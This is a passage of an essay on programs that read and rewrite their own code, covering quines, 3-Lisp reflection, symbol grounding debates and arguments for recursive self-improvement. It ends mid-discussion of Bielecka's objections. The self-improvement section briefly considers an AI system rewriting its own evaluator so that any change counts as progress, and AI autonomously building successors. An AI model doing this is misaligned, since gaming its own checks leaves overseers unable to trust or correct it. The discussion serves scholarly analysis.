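# Programs that read and modify their own code: effects on learning, grounding and self-improvement in AI

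## What it means for a program to read and rewrite its own code

A self-modifying program makes lasting changes to the instructions that govern its own later behaviour. Most software never does this; people write its source code (the text of the program) and change it when needed. But source code is also data, which the same program or another one can read like any other file. Artificial intelligence researchers are interested in such programs because a program that can rework its own methods might learn in ways its designers did not specify, and one that holds a description of itself might have symbols that mean something to it. Some also expect that a program able to improve the part of itself that makes improvements would get better very fast. Attempts to build such programs range from 3-Lisp, a programming language of 1982, to the coding agents of 2026, which combine a language model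 (a neural network that has learned from text) with ordinary software for editing files and running tests.

### One memory for instructions and data

Self-modifying programs depend on a design choice made in 1945. ENIAC, an early electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, took its instructions from cables and switches that people had to set up for each problem. For its successor, EDVAC, the mathematician John von Neumann circulated a draft report that placed instructions and numbers in a single memory. Haigh, Priestley and Rope explain in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that his reasons were practical: the problems that interested him needed a very large memory for numbers, the code would take up little room by comparison, and using one mechanism for both made the machine simpler. Later writers called this arrangement the stored program. Because each instruction is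 stored in memory as a string of digits, a program can fetch it, do arithmetic on it and put it back.

Early programs were to modify their own code for simple tasks, such as adding up a hundred numbers stored in consecutive memory cells. Von Neumann's 1945 design had no instruction for fetching from whichever cell a counter points to, so on every pass through the loop the program would have to add one to the address inside its own fetch instruction. The design allowed programs to change only the addresses in their instructions. One bit in each 32-bit word marked the word as an instruction or a number, and a write to an instruction word replaced only the address, so a program could change where a subtraction got its data but could not turn the subtraction into a jump.

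Designers soon dropped the restriction, but they also made self-modification less necessary by adding conditional jumps and special registers for addresses. Haigh and colleagues note that programmers have for decades considered it a breach of etiquette for code to alter itself while running. The practice is now used mainly in systems software. For instance, a loader must write a program's instructions into memory before the processor can run them.

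The address trick is literally self-modifying code, but it has nothing to do with intelligence, because the programmer foresaw every change. The EDVAC loop also contains no description of itself, so it rewrites its code without reading it in any interesting sense.

### Reading without rewriting

The opposite case is a program that has its full text and changes nothing. An ordinary program can get its text by opening the file that holds it. More surprisingly, it can manage without the file. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. Here is one in the language Python:

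```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Writing such a program seems to require an infinite regress, because the program must contain a quotation of its text, that quotation must contain a quotation of itself, and so on. The program avoids this by using one string twice, as a template and as the material that fills the template. Inside the string, `%r` inserts the string with its quotation marks, `\n` starts a new line and `%%` produces a single percent sign. The second line fills the template with itself, and the output matches the two lines above character for character.

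The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this is not limited to particular languages. His recursion theorem guarantees that a programmer can put the line "obtain my own source code" into any program and that there is always a way to carry it out. More precisely, for any program F that takes two inputs, a piece of source code and some other input x, there is a program e that does on input x exactly what F does on the pair (e, x).

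The proof uses a routine fix(p, q) that takes a two-input program p and returns the text of a one-input program, which is p with q filled in as its first input. Define a program D by D(p, x) = F(fix(p, p), x), let d be the text of D, and set e = fix(d, d). Running e on x means running D on (d, x), which by the definition of D means running F on (fix(d, d), x). Since fix(d, d) is e, this is the same as running F on (e, x). The quine is the special case in which F ignores x and prints its first input.

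A program in any general-purpose programming language can therefore be written to access its own text, and this access gives it no special ability. The text is also not always enough to predict what the program will do. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, from a program's source and input, whether the program will ever stop, and this limit still applies when a program examines its own source.

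AI researchers usually want programs that can both read and rewrite their own code. Reflection is a program's ability to represent its own state or code and to act on that representation. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) describes "program" and "data", in a system that can treat its code as data, as roles that one instance of an item cannot play at the same moment without duplication. A program that inspects itself may therefore be working on a copy. That copy goes out of date unless the system has what designers of reflective languages call causal connection, meaning that a change in either the system or its description changes the other.

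### What an AI system's own code can be

The meaning of "its own code" was obvious for the 1945 machine, but in a 2026 AI system the phrase could refer to any of at least four parts. These parts differ in what a program gains by reading them and in when a change to them takes effect.

| Part | What it is | What reading it offers | When a change takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffold | The ordinary program around a language model: prompts, tools, memory, control flow | Readable text | On the next run, sometimes within the same task |
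| Weights | The numbers that training sets in a neural network and that determine its behaviour | Billions of numbers, with little indication of what each one does | As soon as the network runs with the new values |
| Training code | The programs that produce the weights | Readable text | Only in the next model that comes out of training |
| Evaluator | Whatever decides whether a change stays: a proof, a benchmark score, a human | Readable text where it is a program; little where it is a person's judgement | At the next decision to keep or discard a change |

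Which code a system rewrites affects what we can conclude from a demonstration. An agent can rewrite its scaffold without changing the network inside it. A model that writes training code changes a successor, so the "self" in self-improvement refers to a line of models. A system that can rewrite its evaluator could make any change count as progress.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software, describes this more formally. An agent after t rounds of adaptation is A_t = (S_t, H_t, θ_t), where S is assets such as memory, skills and tools, H is the architecture that organises the work, and θ is the weights. S and H together roughly make up the scaffold. After the agent works on a task, an update mechanism U uses the agent, the record of what it did and the feedback to propose a new version. If the new version is accepted, it becomes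 A_{t+1}. Otherwise the old agent stays in use. Deeper changes, above all to the weights, can affect more of the agent's decisions and are harder to trace or undo.

The training code and evaluator are outside the triple, because they belong to U and to the acceptance decision. Since U takes the current agent as an input, a better agent may well lead to better proposals, but the scheme itself does not change the standard for accepting them.

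Thórisson and colleagues had sorted systems by depth differently. At the lowest level, a system composes new programs from a fixed set of basic actions. At the next, it also creates new basic actions, and at the deepest, it changes how it does both. At every level, some program carries out the change, and the system has a part that it does not modify, at least at that moment. Much of the system's behaviour depends on which part that is.

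### Changed code and improved code

A program that deletes a random line from its own source has modified itself, but it has probably also broken itself. Thórisson and colleagues favour self-programming as a route to general intelligence, but for this reason they concede that the ability alone is no advantage. They think a self-programming system without strong guiding principles is worse off than a conventional one because it can go wrong in more ways.

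A coding agent that repairs a faulty web server has changed the server but may not have changed itself. Zhou and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if four conditions hold: the change affects a component of the agent, it comes from the agent's own coding experience, the agent keeps it and uses it in later work, and that later work goes better. By this standard, when AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, finds one, it is solving a task rather than evolving itself, no matter how good the algorithm is.

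The last condition is the hardest to establish. Suppose an agent fails a test because of an outdated library and stores the rule "always install the newest version". The rule fixes the current task but may break the next one. The passing test is evidence only about the software the agent just wrote. Testing whether the agent itself has improved requires comparing it with a frozen copy of the old version, with equal resources, on tasks that played no part in the update. Otherwise, a gain may come from extra attempts or familiarity with the test.

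### Harnad's learner and the Chinese dictionary

When a program reads its own source code, it receives more symbols, but it is a separate question whether they mean anything to the program. Harnad (1990) gave that question its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. In his account, a symbol system manipulates tokens of arbitrary shape by explicit rules that depend only on the shapes. People can systematically interpret the tokens as standing for horses or bank balances, but the interpretation is in the people, just as the meaning of a book is in its readers. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could come to have meaning for the system itself.

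Harnad imagined a learner who must master Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. An adult who already has a language might conceivably succeed by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, much as cryptologists do when they decipher dead scripts. Harnad thought the task impossible for a learner with no first language, and he argued that a purely symbolic program is in roughly this position. In a footnote, he considers the task just as hopeless even if the learner has everything ever written in Chinese, including computer programs.

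Harnad's own remedy was to ground symbols in sensory input. The system forms analog copies of that input, learns to detect the features that distinguish a horse from anything it might be confused with, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever it detects this way. He suggested neural networks for the learning. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, the system can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and the new symbol gets its meaning from the old ones.

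One reply to this view is that source code differs from the learner's other books. Those books describe things the learner cannot reach, whereas a program's source code describes something inside the same machine. If the code contains a symbol for a memory cell, the program can read that cell, change it and detect the result without a camera or an arm. This provides the causal link that Harnad required between basic symbols and their objects, but the link may not extend far. At best it gives meaning to words for the machine's own parts, and there is no obvious way to define "horse" by combining "cell", "register" and "jump".

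Thórisson and colleagues also favour self-description, but for a different reason. A system that pursues goals has to break them into smaller goals, and it can do this sensibly only if it takes its own abilities into account. They conclude that a system must represent its own capabilities and limits to be grounded in a domain. This makes self-description a requirement for grounding but leaves open whether it provides any. They also seem to me to use "grounded" more loosely than Harnad does, in a sense closer to competence than to meaning.

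Harnad wrote that symbol grounding is a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. He argued that if ungrounded symbols produce all the performance anyone wants, there is no reason to demand that they mean something to the machine. So a program might rewrite itself very effectively even if its symbols mean nothing to it. Harnad did expect that grounding might bring practical gains, especially in robotics and machine vision.

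### The argument for recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an improved system is better at making the next improvement, repeatedly. The classic argument that machines could enter such a process comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. An ultraintelligent machine, as Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined it, far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. With its tacit steps written out, the argument runs:

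1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself, since people designed it.
4. The better machine is also a better designer, so the same step applies to it in turn.
5. Each round yields enough, and soon enough, to keep the sequence going.
6. Machine intelligence therefore leaves human intelligence far behind.

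In Good's argument, one machine designs another as an engineer would, so the argument does not depend on source code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought self-modification into it with the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as a general AI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. A seed AI could start with very modest intelligence and improve over many rounds. This replaces the first premise with a much weaker one, because people need only build a program good enough at programming to improve itself. But the argument then relies more heavily on premises 4 and 5, which must hold from the start, when the program is still a poor engineer.

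Most of the dispute concerns those two premises. In 2007, J. Storrs Hall pointed out that even if humans can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind can build another equal, it does not follow that either humans or machines can keep improving without limit. For premise 5, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its gains in intelligence to improve itself. The size of those returns does not follow from the premises. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and states that AI has not reached it.

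### A compiler that compiles itself

An optimising compiler is an example of a program that can improve itself and then stop improving. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and an optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so that they run faster. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile itself.

Let S be the source code of an optimising compiler. An older compiler without optimisation translates S into a program, C1. C1 produces fast code but runs slowly itself, because the older compiler didn't optimise it. When C1 compiles S, the result, C2, is the same compiler in optimised form. The compiler has improved itself without a human writing any new code. If C1 took sixty seconds to compile S, C2 might take thirty.

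Now C2 compiles S to make C3. C1 and C2 come from the same source, so they carry out the same translation and differ only in speed. Given the same input they produce the same output:

C3 = C2(S) = C1(S) = C2

C3 and every later version are identical to C2, so the process has reached a fixed point. The build procedure for GCC, a widely used compiler, uses this as a check. It compiles the compiler in three stages and compares the results of the last two, because a difference would point to a fault.

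Premise 4 of the argument above fails here. C2 is faster than C1 but no better at finding optimisations, because all its optimisations are in S, which never changed. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares such a compiler to someone on a salary of $100,000 who buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. Their income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there, whereas compound growth would require them to keep reinvesting the payments. He proposes distinguishing one-off from compounding improvement by giving the system a sudden windfall and checking whether its rate of improvement rises. With a processor ten times faster, the compiler would only produce the same C2 sooner.

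The outcome changes if the compiler instead spends exactly one minute searching for optimisations and keeps the best it finds. A faster version gets through more of the search in that minute, so C3 may be better than C2, and C4 better than C3. The sequence may still level off after a few rounds, once the search has found everything it can, and only a new search method would restart it. Replying to the economist Robin Hanson in the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that most AIs would not take off and that a loop can stall for a very long time when its output is flat.

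Whether any particular system resembles the single bond or the reinvested one depends on details: what it can read, what it can rewrite, what stays fixed, and what checks the changes. With those details in hand, there are three questions to put to each system:

- **Learning.** Does access to its own code let the program learn something that it could not have learned with its methods fixed, and does the gain hold up on new tasks?
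- **Grounding.** Do the program's symbols, including those for its own parts, mean anything to the program, or only to the people who read them?
- **Pace.** Does each improvement make the next one larger, quicker or cheaper to find, or does the process level off as it does for the compiler?

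## 3-Lisp, and whether a computer understands symbols for its own parts

In the summer of 1976, the student Brian Cantwell Smith was working at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center on KRL, a language for representing knowledge. To learn it, he tried to describe KRL in KRL. He gave up the exercise but kept the idea of a system whose descriptions of itself would govern what it did. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith (1982) developed the idea for the programming language Lisp and called the result 3-Lisp. Lisp suited this because its programs are nested lists, which are also its ordinary data, so one Lisp program can easily take apart and rebuild another.

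### A description that the running program can use

An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions in another program. An interpreter for Lisp can be written in Lisp itself. This is called a metacircular interpreter, and it gives a complete account of how Lisp programs run, in a form that Lisp programs can read. But a running program gains little from having this account, because it describes Lisp programs in general and contains nothing about what this program is doing now. *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (Smith, 1984) compares such a system to a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without noticing that the lecture applies to him.

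He illustrates what is missing with a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs a description of what they were doing when they capsized, the bank to stand on while they think, and a way for their conclusions to change how they paddle.

A description of a running Lisp program at a given moment has two main parts. The environment is the list of variable names with their current values. The continuation is the work that remains once the current step has a result. For instance, while the interpreter evaluates `(* 2 3)` inside `(+ 11 (* 2 3))`, the continuation is "add the result to 11 and print the sum". Ordinary Lisp interpreters kept track of both, but programs could access them only through debugging facilities that differed between versions of Lisp.

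### The tower of interpreters

In 3-Lisp, a user's program behaves as if it ran on an interpreter written in 3-Lisp. That interpreter is also a 3-Lisp program, so a second copy runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on without end. Each level has its own environment and continuation.

Most procedures run at the level where the program calls them. A reflective procedure runs one level up, among the interpreter's own code. It receives the arguments of the call as unprocessed expressions, together with the environment and the continuation, all as ordinary data. These are the structures that the interpreter was about to use, so what the procedure does with them determines what happens next below. Smith gives a very small example:

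```lisp
(define three
  (lambda reflect [[] env cont]
    (cont '3)))
```

The word `reflect` makes the procedure reflective, and the empty brackets mean that it takes no arguments. Suppose a user types `(+ 11 (three))`.

1. The interpreter finds that `+` is ordinary addition, so it works out the arguments first. The numeral 11 needs no work.
2. It reaches `(three)`, looks up the name and finds a reflective procedure. Instead of interpreting the body, it calls the procedure directly as part of its own code. It passes along an empty list of arguments, the current environment and the continuation, which is "put the result after 11, then add".
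3. The procedure gives the numeral 3 to the continuation. The quotation mark is there because the interpreter handles pieces of program text, and at its level the result is a numeral.
4. The continuation completes the list of arguments and performs the addition, and the answer is 14.

An ordinary procedure that returned 3 would have had the same effect, but Smith's `quit` does something no ordinary procedure can. It receives the same inputs and returns the symbol `QUIT!` without calling the continuation, which represents the rest of the computation. If the user types `(+ 11 (quit))`, the addition never happens because it was part of that continuation.

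Pattie Maes, in *Computational reflection*, gives an example that also uses the environment. Her procedure `boundp-else-bind-to-one` looks up a variable and passes on its value if it has one, or otherwise sets it to 1. With x equal to 36 and y equal to 12, the expression `(/ x (boundp-else-bind-to-one y))` gives 3. If y has no value, it gives 36. An ordinary Lisp procedure could not do this, because the interpreter evaluates the arguments before the call and would stop with an error at y.

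No machine can run infinitely many interpreters, but nearly all the levels do nothing except run the level below in the standard way. Smith argued that these levels need no storage of their own, so a finite program can imitate the whole tower. The 3-Lisp interpreter is 34 lines long, and only one of those lines calls a reflective procedure. The web page *3-lisp* explains that the implementation creates a higher level when a program calls for one. Its author retyped the code from the thesis and got it to run on a modern Lisp after a few changes. In 1984 Smith had not yet worked out a mathematical account of 3-Lisp. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) describes the tower without relying on reflection.

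A 3-Lisp program can read and change its procedures, its environment and its continuation. It has no access to the activity that runs the code, because Smith had no theory of what a process is and so could not represent one. Maes thinks a limit like this is unavoidable, since a system must keep running while it changes itself and so needs a core that it cannot alter.

3-Lisp does not check the changes that reflective procedures make. A reflective procedure can lose a calculation as well as rescue one, and Maes warns that programmers may no longer be able to tell what a program will do by reading its text. The language also has no method of learning. Smith believed that reflection helps people learn from unexpected situations, but in 3-Lisp a programmer has to write each reflective procedure in advance. Many of the changes are also temporary. When `quit` discards a continuation, it affects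 only that calculation and does not permanently modify the program.

### Causal connection

Smith required the link between a system and its self-description to work in both directions. He compared this to a magic kingdom where a cake automatically yields its recipe, and vice versa. Maes applies this kind of link, called causal connection, to any domain a system represents, and defines a reflective system as one that reasons about itself in a causally connected way.

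Her first illustration of causal connection is a robot arm. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. When the domain is the system itself, the system's description of itself is always accurate, and its behaviour always complies with that description. A program's log of its own actions can at best be accurate, because editing the log doesn't change what the program does. The definition does not depend on the type of system, and researchers have since tested language models for a similar link.

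3-Lisp's self-description is causally connected to the system because it is the interpreter that runs the program, so there is no second copy to go out of date. The drawback, according to Maes, is that the same code must be a good basis for reasoning about the system and also run it efficiently.

Causal connection does not explain why a stored number represents the position of an arm. Maes's definition starts from structures that already represent things and requires that the structures and those things change together. A program could meet this requirement even if its symbols meant something only to the engineers.

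### What a symbol stands for and what it makes the machine do

Smith thought that a language for reflection needed a clear account of meaning, and that Lisp lacked one. His example is `(+ 1 (prog (setq a 2) a))`, which sets the variable `a` to 2 and then adds 1 to its value. The expression stands for the number three, while processing it returns the numeral 3 and leaves `a` set to 2. Smith calls what an expression stands for its declarative import, and the effects and results of processing it its procedural consequence. The two are easy to confuse here because the number and the numeral look alike on the page, though only the numeral is inside the machine.

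Evaluation in ordinary Lisp mixes up simplifying an expression with finding what it stands for. If an expression stands for something outside the machine, such as a number, evaluation returns another expression for the same thing, so `(+ 1 2)` gives `3`. If it stands for something inside the machine, evaluation returns that thing, so `'2`, which stands for the numeral 2, gives the numeral. Every Lisp of the time therefore accepted `(+ 1 '2)` and answered 3, although a numeral is a piece of text and cannot be added to anything. This confusion does little harm in most programs, but a program that works on its own text has to keep track of whether it is dealing with an expression or with what the expression stands for.

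Smith therefore designed an intermediate language, 2-Lisp, that separates the two jobs. Processing simplifies an expression where possible without changing what it stands for, and the programmer uses separate operators to move between an expression and its object. For example, `'2` stands for the numeral `2` in memory, but processing `'2` yields `'2` however often the machine does so. So the distinction between a symbol and its object applies even when the object is inside the machine.

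If processing does not determine what a symbol stands for, something else must, and Smith appealed to how programmers understand the language. He argued that nobody could learn Lisp without learning that its numerals stand for numbers and that the symbol `NIL` can stand for falsity. In the preface to his thesis, he adds that 3-Lisp was running before he had spelled out what its symbols stood for, because an implementation explicitly encodes only procedural consequence. On this account, 3-Lisp can have full access to its own code, but what its symbols stand for still depends on how people understand the language.

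### Sloman's internal semantics

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argued in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) that some symbols do mean something to the machine itself. The paper begins with what he calls the semantic linkage problem, which is that anyone who uses a symbol to refer to an object seems to need some other way of relating to that object. Translating the symbol into other symbols does not help, as with Harnad's Chinese dictionary. Yet people refer to Julius Caesar and to things that never existed, so reference cannot always depend on a direct causal link with the object.

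The problem is much easier when the object is part of the symbol's user. Computer memory consists of numbered cells, and when a processor carries out an instruction containing the number 5012, its circuits access cell 5012. According to Sloman, a symbol refers to an object for a given machine if the symbol makes the machine's activities relate to or involve that object, and it denotes an action if it makes the machine perform that action. These links hold whether or not anyone interprets the symbols.

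Two years earlier, Drew McDermott of Yale had denied that robots contain any such links. In the panel discussion *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols?*, he described a robot whose sensors produce the expression `(CAR-COMING)`, from which it infers that it should jump. Engineers can explain the robot's success by reading the expression as "a car is coming". They could also read it as "rice pudding is present", but then the sensors would nearly always be wrong. McDermott concluded that the good interpretation helps explain the robot but plays no part in how it works, because there is nothing inside a robot to connect a symbol to. His argument is persuasive for cars, but a memory cell is inside the robot, and the processor uses the symbol to reach it.

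Sloman regarded understanding as a cluster of abilities without a clear boundary, and he did not claim that a link of this kind amounts to human understanding. He listed thirteen typical conditions for using a language, several of which ordinary computers meet without any AI program. For example, they form complex instructions out of simple ones, make actions depend on tests, and use some symbols to count. Another condition is that the user can examine, compare and change its own symbols, an ability Sloman suspected some kinds of learning might require. 3-Lisp meets this condition more fully than most languages, because its programs can also inspect the interpreter's state.

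Sloman found it harder to explain how a machine could understand truth. Suppose a machine uses 1 for true and 0 for false. If people swap the labels "true" and "false", and also "and" and "or", all the machine's basic logical operations still come out right, so the circuits don't determine which symbol means "true". Smith could explain the meaning of `NIL` by what programmers learn, but Sloman wanted an explanation that depended on the machine. A machine could give true and false statements different roles by checking its stored statements and rejecting those that fail. Sloman found a deeper difference in machines with their own goals, because true beliefs generally lead to plans that work.

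He conjectured from the simple internal cases, without offering a proof, that more sophisticated kinds of meaning are possible only if they build on this internal semantics.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following a program's rules by hand and producing answers that seemed to come from a Chinese speaker, although he understood no Chinese. The same objection applies to symbols for a machine's own parts, because the fact that a number causes the processor to fetch the contents of a cell does not mean the machine understands that process.

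If pressing a button marked "2" makes a photocopier produce two copies, then by Sloman's definition the signal from that button denotes an action to the photocopier. But Sloman says that photocopiers understand nothing. The causal definition must therefore be too weak on its own, and his case depends on the other conditions, which computers meet and photocopiers do not. The difference between computers and photocopiers is then one of degree, as he intended, but more causation will not persuade someone who thinks that causation contributes nothing to understanding.

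Sloman agreed with Searle that the right behaviour is not enough for understanding, since a huge table of prepared answers could pass any finite set of tests and then fail on the next question. He also agreed that understanding needs machinery with the right causal powers, and pointed out that a person working through millions of steps would get bored and make mistakes. But he denied that computers must lack those powers. He thought Searle had refuted only the extreme claim that every way of running a suitable program would produce understanding.

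In his other reply, he asked for a precise account of what is missing. A simulated tornado gets no one wet, he observed, but a robot can really obey commands and teach people things. This is a difficulty for Searle but does not refute him. Searle can point to the difference between reading English and copying Chinese characters, which he would notice in his own case even without a theory of it.

Self-reference does weaken the Chinese room example, however. Suppose one Chinese character in the rules always sends Searle to the third drawer. He soon learns what the character refers to in those rules, though he still doesn't know which character means "horse". Searle could respond that he learns this because he is a conscious person who can see the drawer, while a processor sees nothing. He would then be accepting that the symbol is linked to the drawer and disputing only whether a processor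 is the kind of thing that can understand the link. Sloman thought that once people have described in detail how a machine resembles and differs from a human being, the remaining question of whether it really thinks or feels is ultimately an ethical one about how to treat it.

If Sloman is right, a computer's symbols for its own cells and operations have a primitive meaning that does not come from its users. This does not require access to source code, because any computer running ordinary machine instructions would have such symbols. This kind of meaning covers only part of a program's text. In a payroll program, the variable `salary` leads the machine to a cell that contains a number, but only people know that the number is somebody's wage. Reading its own source code can give the program information about where `salary` occurs and what the code does with it, but does not strengthen the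 variable's connection to wages.

### From memory cells to the outside world

Harnad's objection that words for the outside world stay ungrounded would be decisive if Sloman had tried to define them in terms of memory cells, but he explained their meaning partly through their relations to other symbols. In geometry, the axioms give "point" and "line" part of their meaning, because only certain structures satisfy all the axioms. Similarly, a person blind from birth can learn much of what colour words mean through their connections with words such as "surface" and "stripe". Sloman extended the idea to programs that see and act. If a program uses a data structure to guide its actions and predict the results, only some possible environments would fit the predictions. More than one world may fit the axioms or predictions, so these meanings remain partly open.

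Internal semantics has a role here, although Sloman does not say so explicitly. Axioms constrain a machine's concepts only if the machine draws inferences from them, which involves comparing, storing and changing symbols in its own memory. This gives the conjecture some support for machines that work this way, but it does not rule out the possibility that other designs could refer to the world.

Harnad's grounding proposal looks like a counterexample to Sloman's conjecture. Harnad's system learns to recognise horses through its senses and attaches a name to them, apparently without any symbols for its own parts. But Sloman counts internal patterns that a system can test for among its parts, so he could reply that "horse" refers first to a pattern the system tests for in its sensory input, and through that pattern to horses. This reply saves the conjecture but weakens it to a claim that Harnad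 could probably accept.

A more substantial disagreement concerns how much contact with the world a system needs. Sloman compares a program that has cameras, mechanical arms and a text terminal with one that has only the terminal but contains the same code, except the parts that handle the cameras and arms. He argues that the second program can think about the same world, much as a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen does. It still needs some causal link to that world to refer to a particular thing, such as the Tower of London. Without one, it could think only that there is some world with certain features. Text from someone who has been in contact with the world can provide the link indirectly.

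Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary also has text from people who have seen horses, and Harnad, writing five years later, considered the task hopeless. But the learner starts with only symbols, whereas Sloman's second program retains structures rich enough to support perception, even though it never perceives anything. Sloman's argument therefore suggests, at most, that a machine already organised for perceiving can refer to the world through text. It doesn't settle whether a machine could acquire that organisation from text alone.

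### Smith's later views

Smith had described 3-Lisp from the start as a limited form of reflection. His 1984 paper defined reflection broadly, as the ability to reason about one's own thinking, behaviour and situation in the world. According to Maes, by 1986 he was using "introspection" for what she called reflection. He called a system reflective only if it could represent itself in relation to the surrounding world, for instance by checking whether its data accurately represented their subject. The payroll program would have to check whether `salary` matched what people were actually paid. Maes wrote that nobody had yet built such a system.

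Smith continued to move away from purely formal accounts of computing. *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) criticizes the formal tradition and argues for a metaphysics in which systems are embedded in the world and participate in it. He returned to 3-Lisp in *Computational Reflections*, which Booktopia dates to 12 May 2026. There he writes that his repairs of the 1980s did not go deep enough and left confusions between signs and what they signify, and between models and what they model. He describes computing as an interplay of meaning and mechanism, and argues that even calling a pattern of bits an instruction goes beyond the physical facts about the machine.

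To support this, Smith imagines a memory in two halves, one holding what people call the program and the other its data. Changing either half can change what the computer does. People describe a change to the first half as running a different program and a change to the second as running the same program on different data, but Smith says that nothing in the bit patterns justifies the distinction.

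Sloman could answer that the processor treats the patterns differently, since it executes some and only reads others. This answer works less well for interpreters than for simple machine code, because an interpreter reads the user's program as data and the processor executes only the interpreter. In 3-Lisp, the same text is a program at one level and data at the next. Sloman's example of the memory cell is less open to this objection, since the number 5012 in an instruction leads the processor to the same cell whatever people call it. Sloman counts that as a primitive form of reference, but Smith still considers it only mechanism.

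## Two agent designs meant to give symbols meaning from within

Sloman's memory cell gives a machine something to refer to, but engineers chose the symbol for it. Two later designs would let an agent produce its own symbols and give them meaning. One is a robot that reads its own internal states and names them. The other is an agent modelled on living organisms. It keeps varying its own structure, and its symbols get their meaning from the part they play in controlling that variation.

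### No meaning built in and none supplied

*A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2007) sets a strict test for any solution, called the zero semantic commitment condition. An agent must not start with built-in meanings, and nobody who already understands symbols may add them later. The agent can have sensors, motors, memory and learning rules, as long as none of these already involves meaning. A robot that learns the word "horse" from photographs labelled by people would fail, because the labels depend on those people's understanding of the word.

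In an earlier review, *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi applied this condition to eight proposals and concluded that none met it. One difficulty was that an agent that turns sensor data into a representation of a horse has to keep some features and ignore others. In their view, this always relies on criteria that already involve meaning.

Their own theory, action-based semantics, starts from the internal states that an agent's actions put it in, which require no such choice. When a robot turns left, the turn puts it in a particular internal state, and that state is the first meaning of whatever symbol the robot attaches to it. The symbol therefore names the action through the state. The purpose of the action doesn't affect this meaning, because a robot that turns left to avoid a chair enters the same state as one that turns left by accident.

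### How the robot gets one symbol

Taddeo and Floridi's example is FOTOC, an imagined robot that moves around a laboratory with a light sensor on each side. It consists of machine 1, which deals with the environment, and machine 2, which deals only with machine 1. FOTOC would get a symbol for darkness as follows.

1. The robot enters a dark corner, and machine 1 goes into a state S_dark. Every dark place produces the same state, because machine 1 does not distinguish degrees of darkness.
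2. Machine 1 passes the state to machine 2 without interpreting it.
3. Machine 2 takes in the state at a coarser resolution, which its hardware fixes. Some differences between states disappear at this step.
4. Machine 2 searches its memory for a state that it cannot tell apart from this one. It finds none, so it takes an unused symbol from its stock, say Sym7. The choice is arbitrary.
5. It stores the pair (S_dark, Sym7).
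6. In the next dark corner, machine 2 finds the stored pair and produces Sym7 again.

If e is an encounter with the environment, machine 1's state is f(e) and the symbol is g(f(e)). The robot works only with a state that darkness causes, not with the darkness itself. The coarse resolution also produces general symbols. If machine 2 cannot distinguish the state for turning left from the state for turning right, it uses one symbol for both, which an observer might translate as "turning".

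The architecture comes from research on reflection, the ability 3-Lisp gave programs. But machine 2 reads machine 1's states rather than its program. In these six steps, machine 2 writes only to its own memory, and what it writes there doesn't change how the robot steers.

### Hebb's rule and local selection

Step 6 requires a rule for using symbols consistently, and a critic could suspect that the rule brings in meaning unnoticed. Taddeo and Floridi therefore imagine a first generation of agents without this rule. In these agents, machine 2 does not check its memory and may use one symbol for several states or several symbols for one state.

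The missing rule could develop through learning. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Similarly, each time machine 2 happens to pair S_dark with Sym7, the link between them strengthens and the pairing becomes more likely. A pairing that by chance occurs more often than others early on will eventually become stable.

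However, Hebb's rule favours stable pairings, so it might itself be an outside standard of success. In reply, Taddeo and Floridi appeal to an evolutionary algorithm called ELSA. Its agents live in separate niches with limited energy, and each agent's success depends on the energy it can get in its own niche, not on a central ranking of the population. Agents with the same feature share the energy available for it, so crowding reduces each agent's share and the population stays varied. If the energy in some niches goes to agents that form stable pairings, those agents will spread there, although no programmer has told them which symbol to use.

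Communication comes later, in another imagined scenario where agents have to feed and to hide from three kinds of predator. One agent produces a symbol and another responds by opening its mouth or hiding. Agents that hide at the right time tend to survive, and they learn to link the symbol they heard to their own state. Agents with very general symbols and agents with very specific ones can come to share a vocabulary this way, which keeps the symbols from becoming too general to be useful. Taddeo and Floridi stress that each agent has grounded symbols before it communicates, which separates their theory from Wittgenstein's later view that words get their meaning from use in a community.

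Taddeo and Floridi describe a design but report no robot or simulation, and they offer the evolutionary scenario as only one possible route. The scenario is meant to show that an agent could meet their condition, so it has to be sound as an argument.

### Bielecka's and Müller's objections

The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka thinks this is probably one of the best-developed attempts at the problem, but she doesn't think it works. She finds the tie between symbols and internal states far too loose, because it depends on the resolution at which the machines operate. For instance, if machine 2's resolution were low enough, it might use one symbol for both dark corners and left turns, and the theory gives no reason to consider that a bad grouping.

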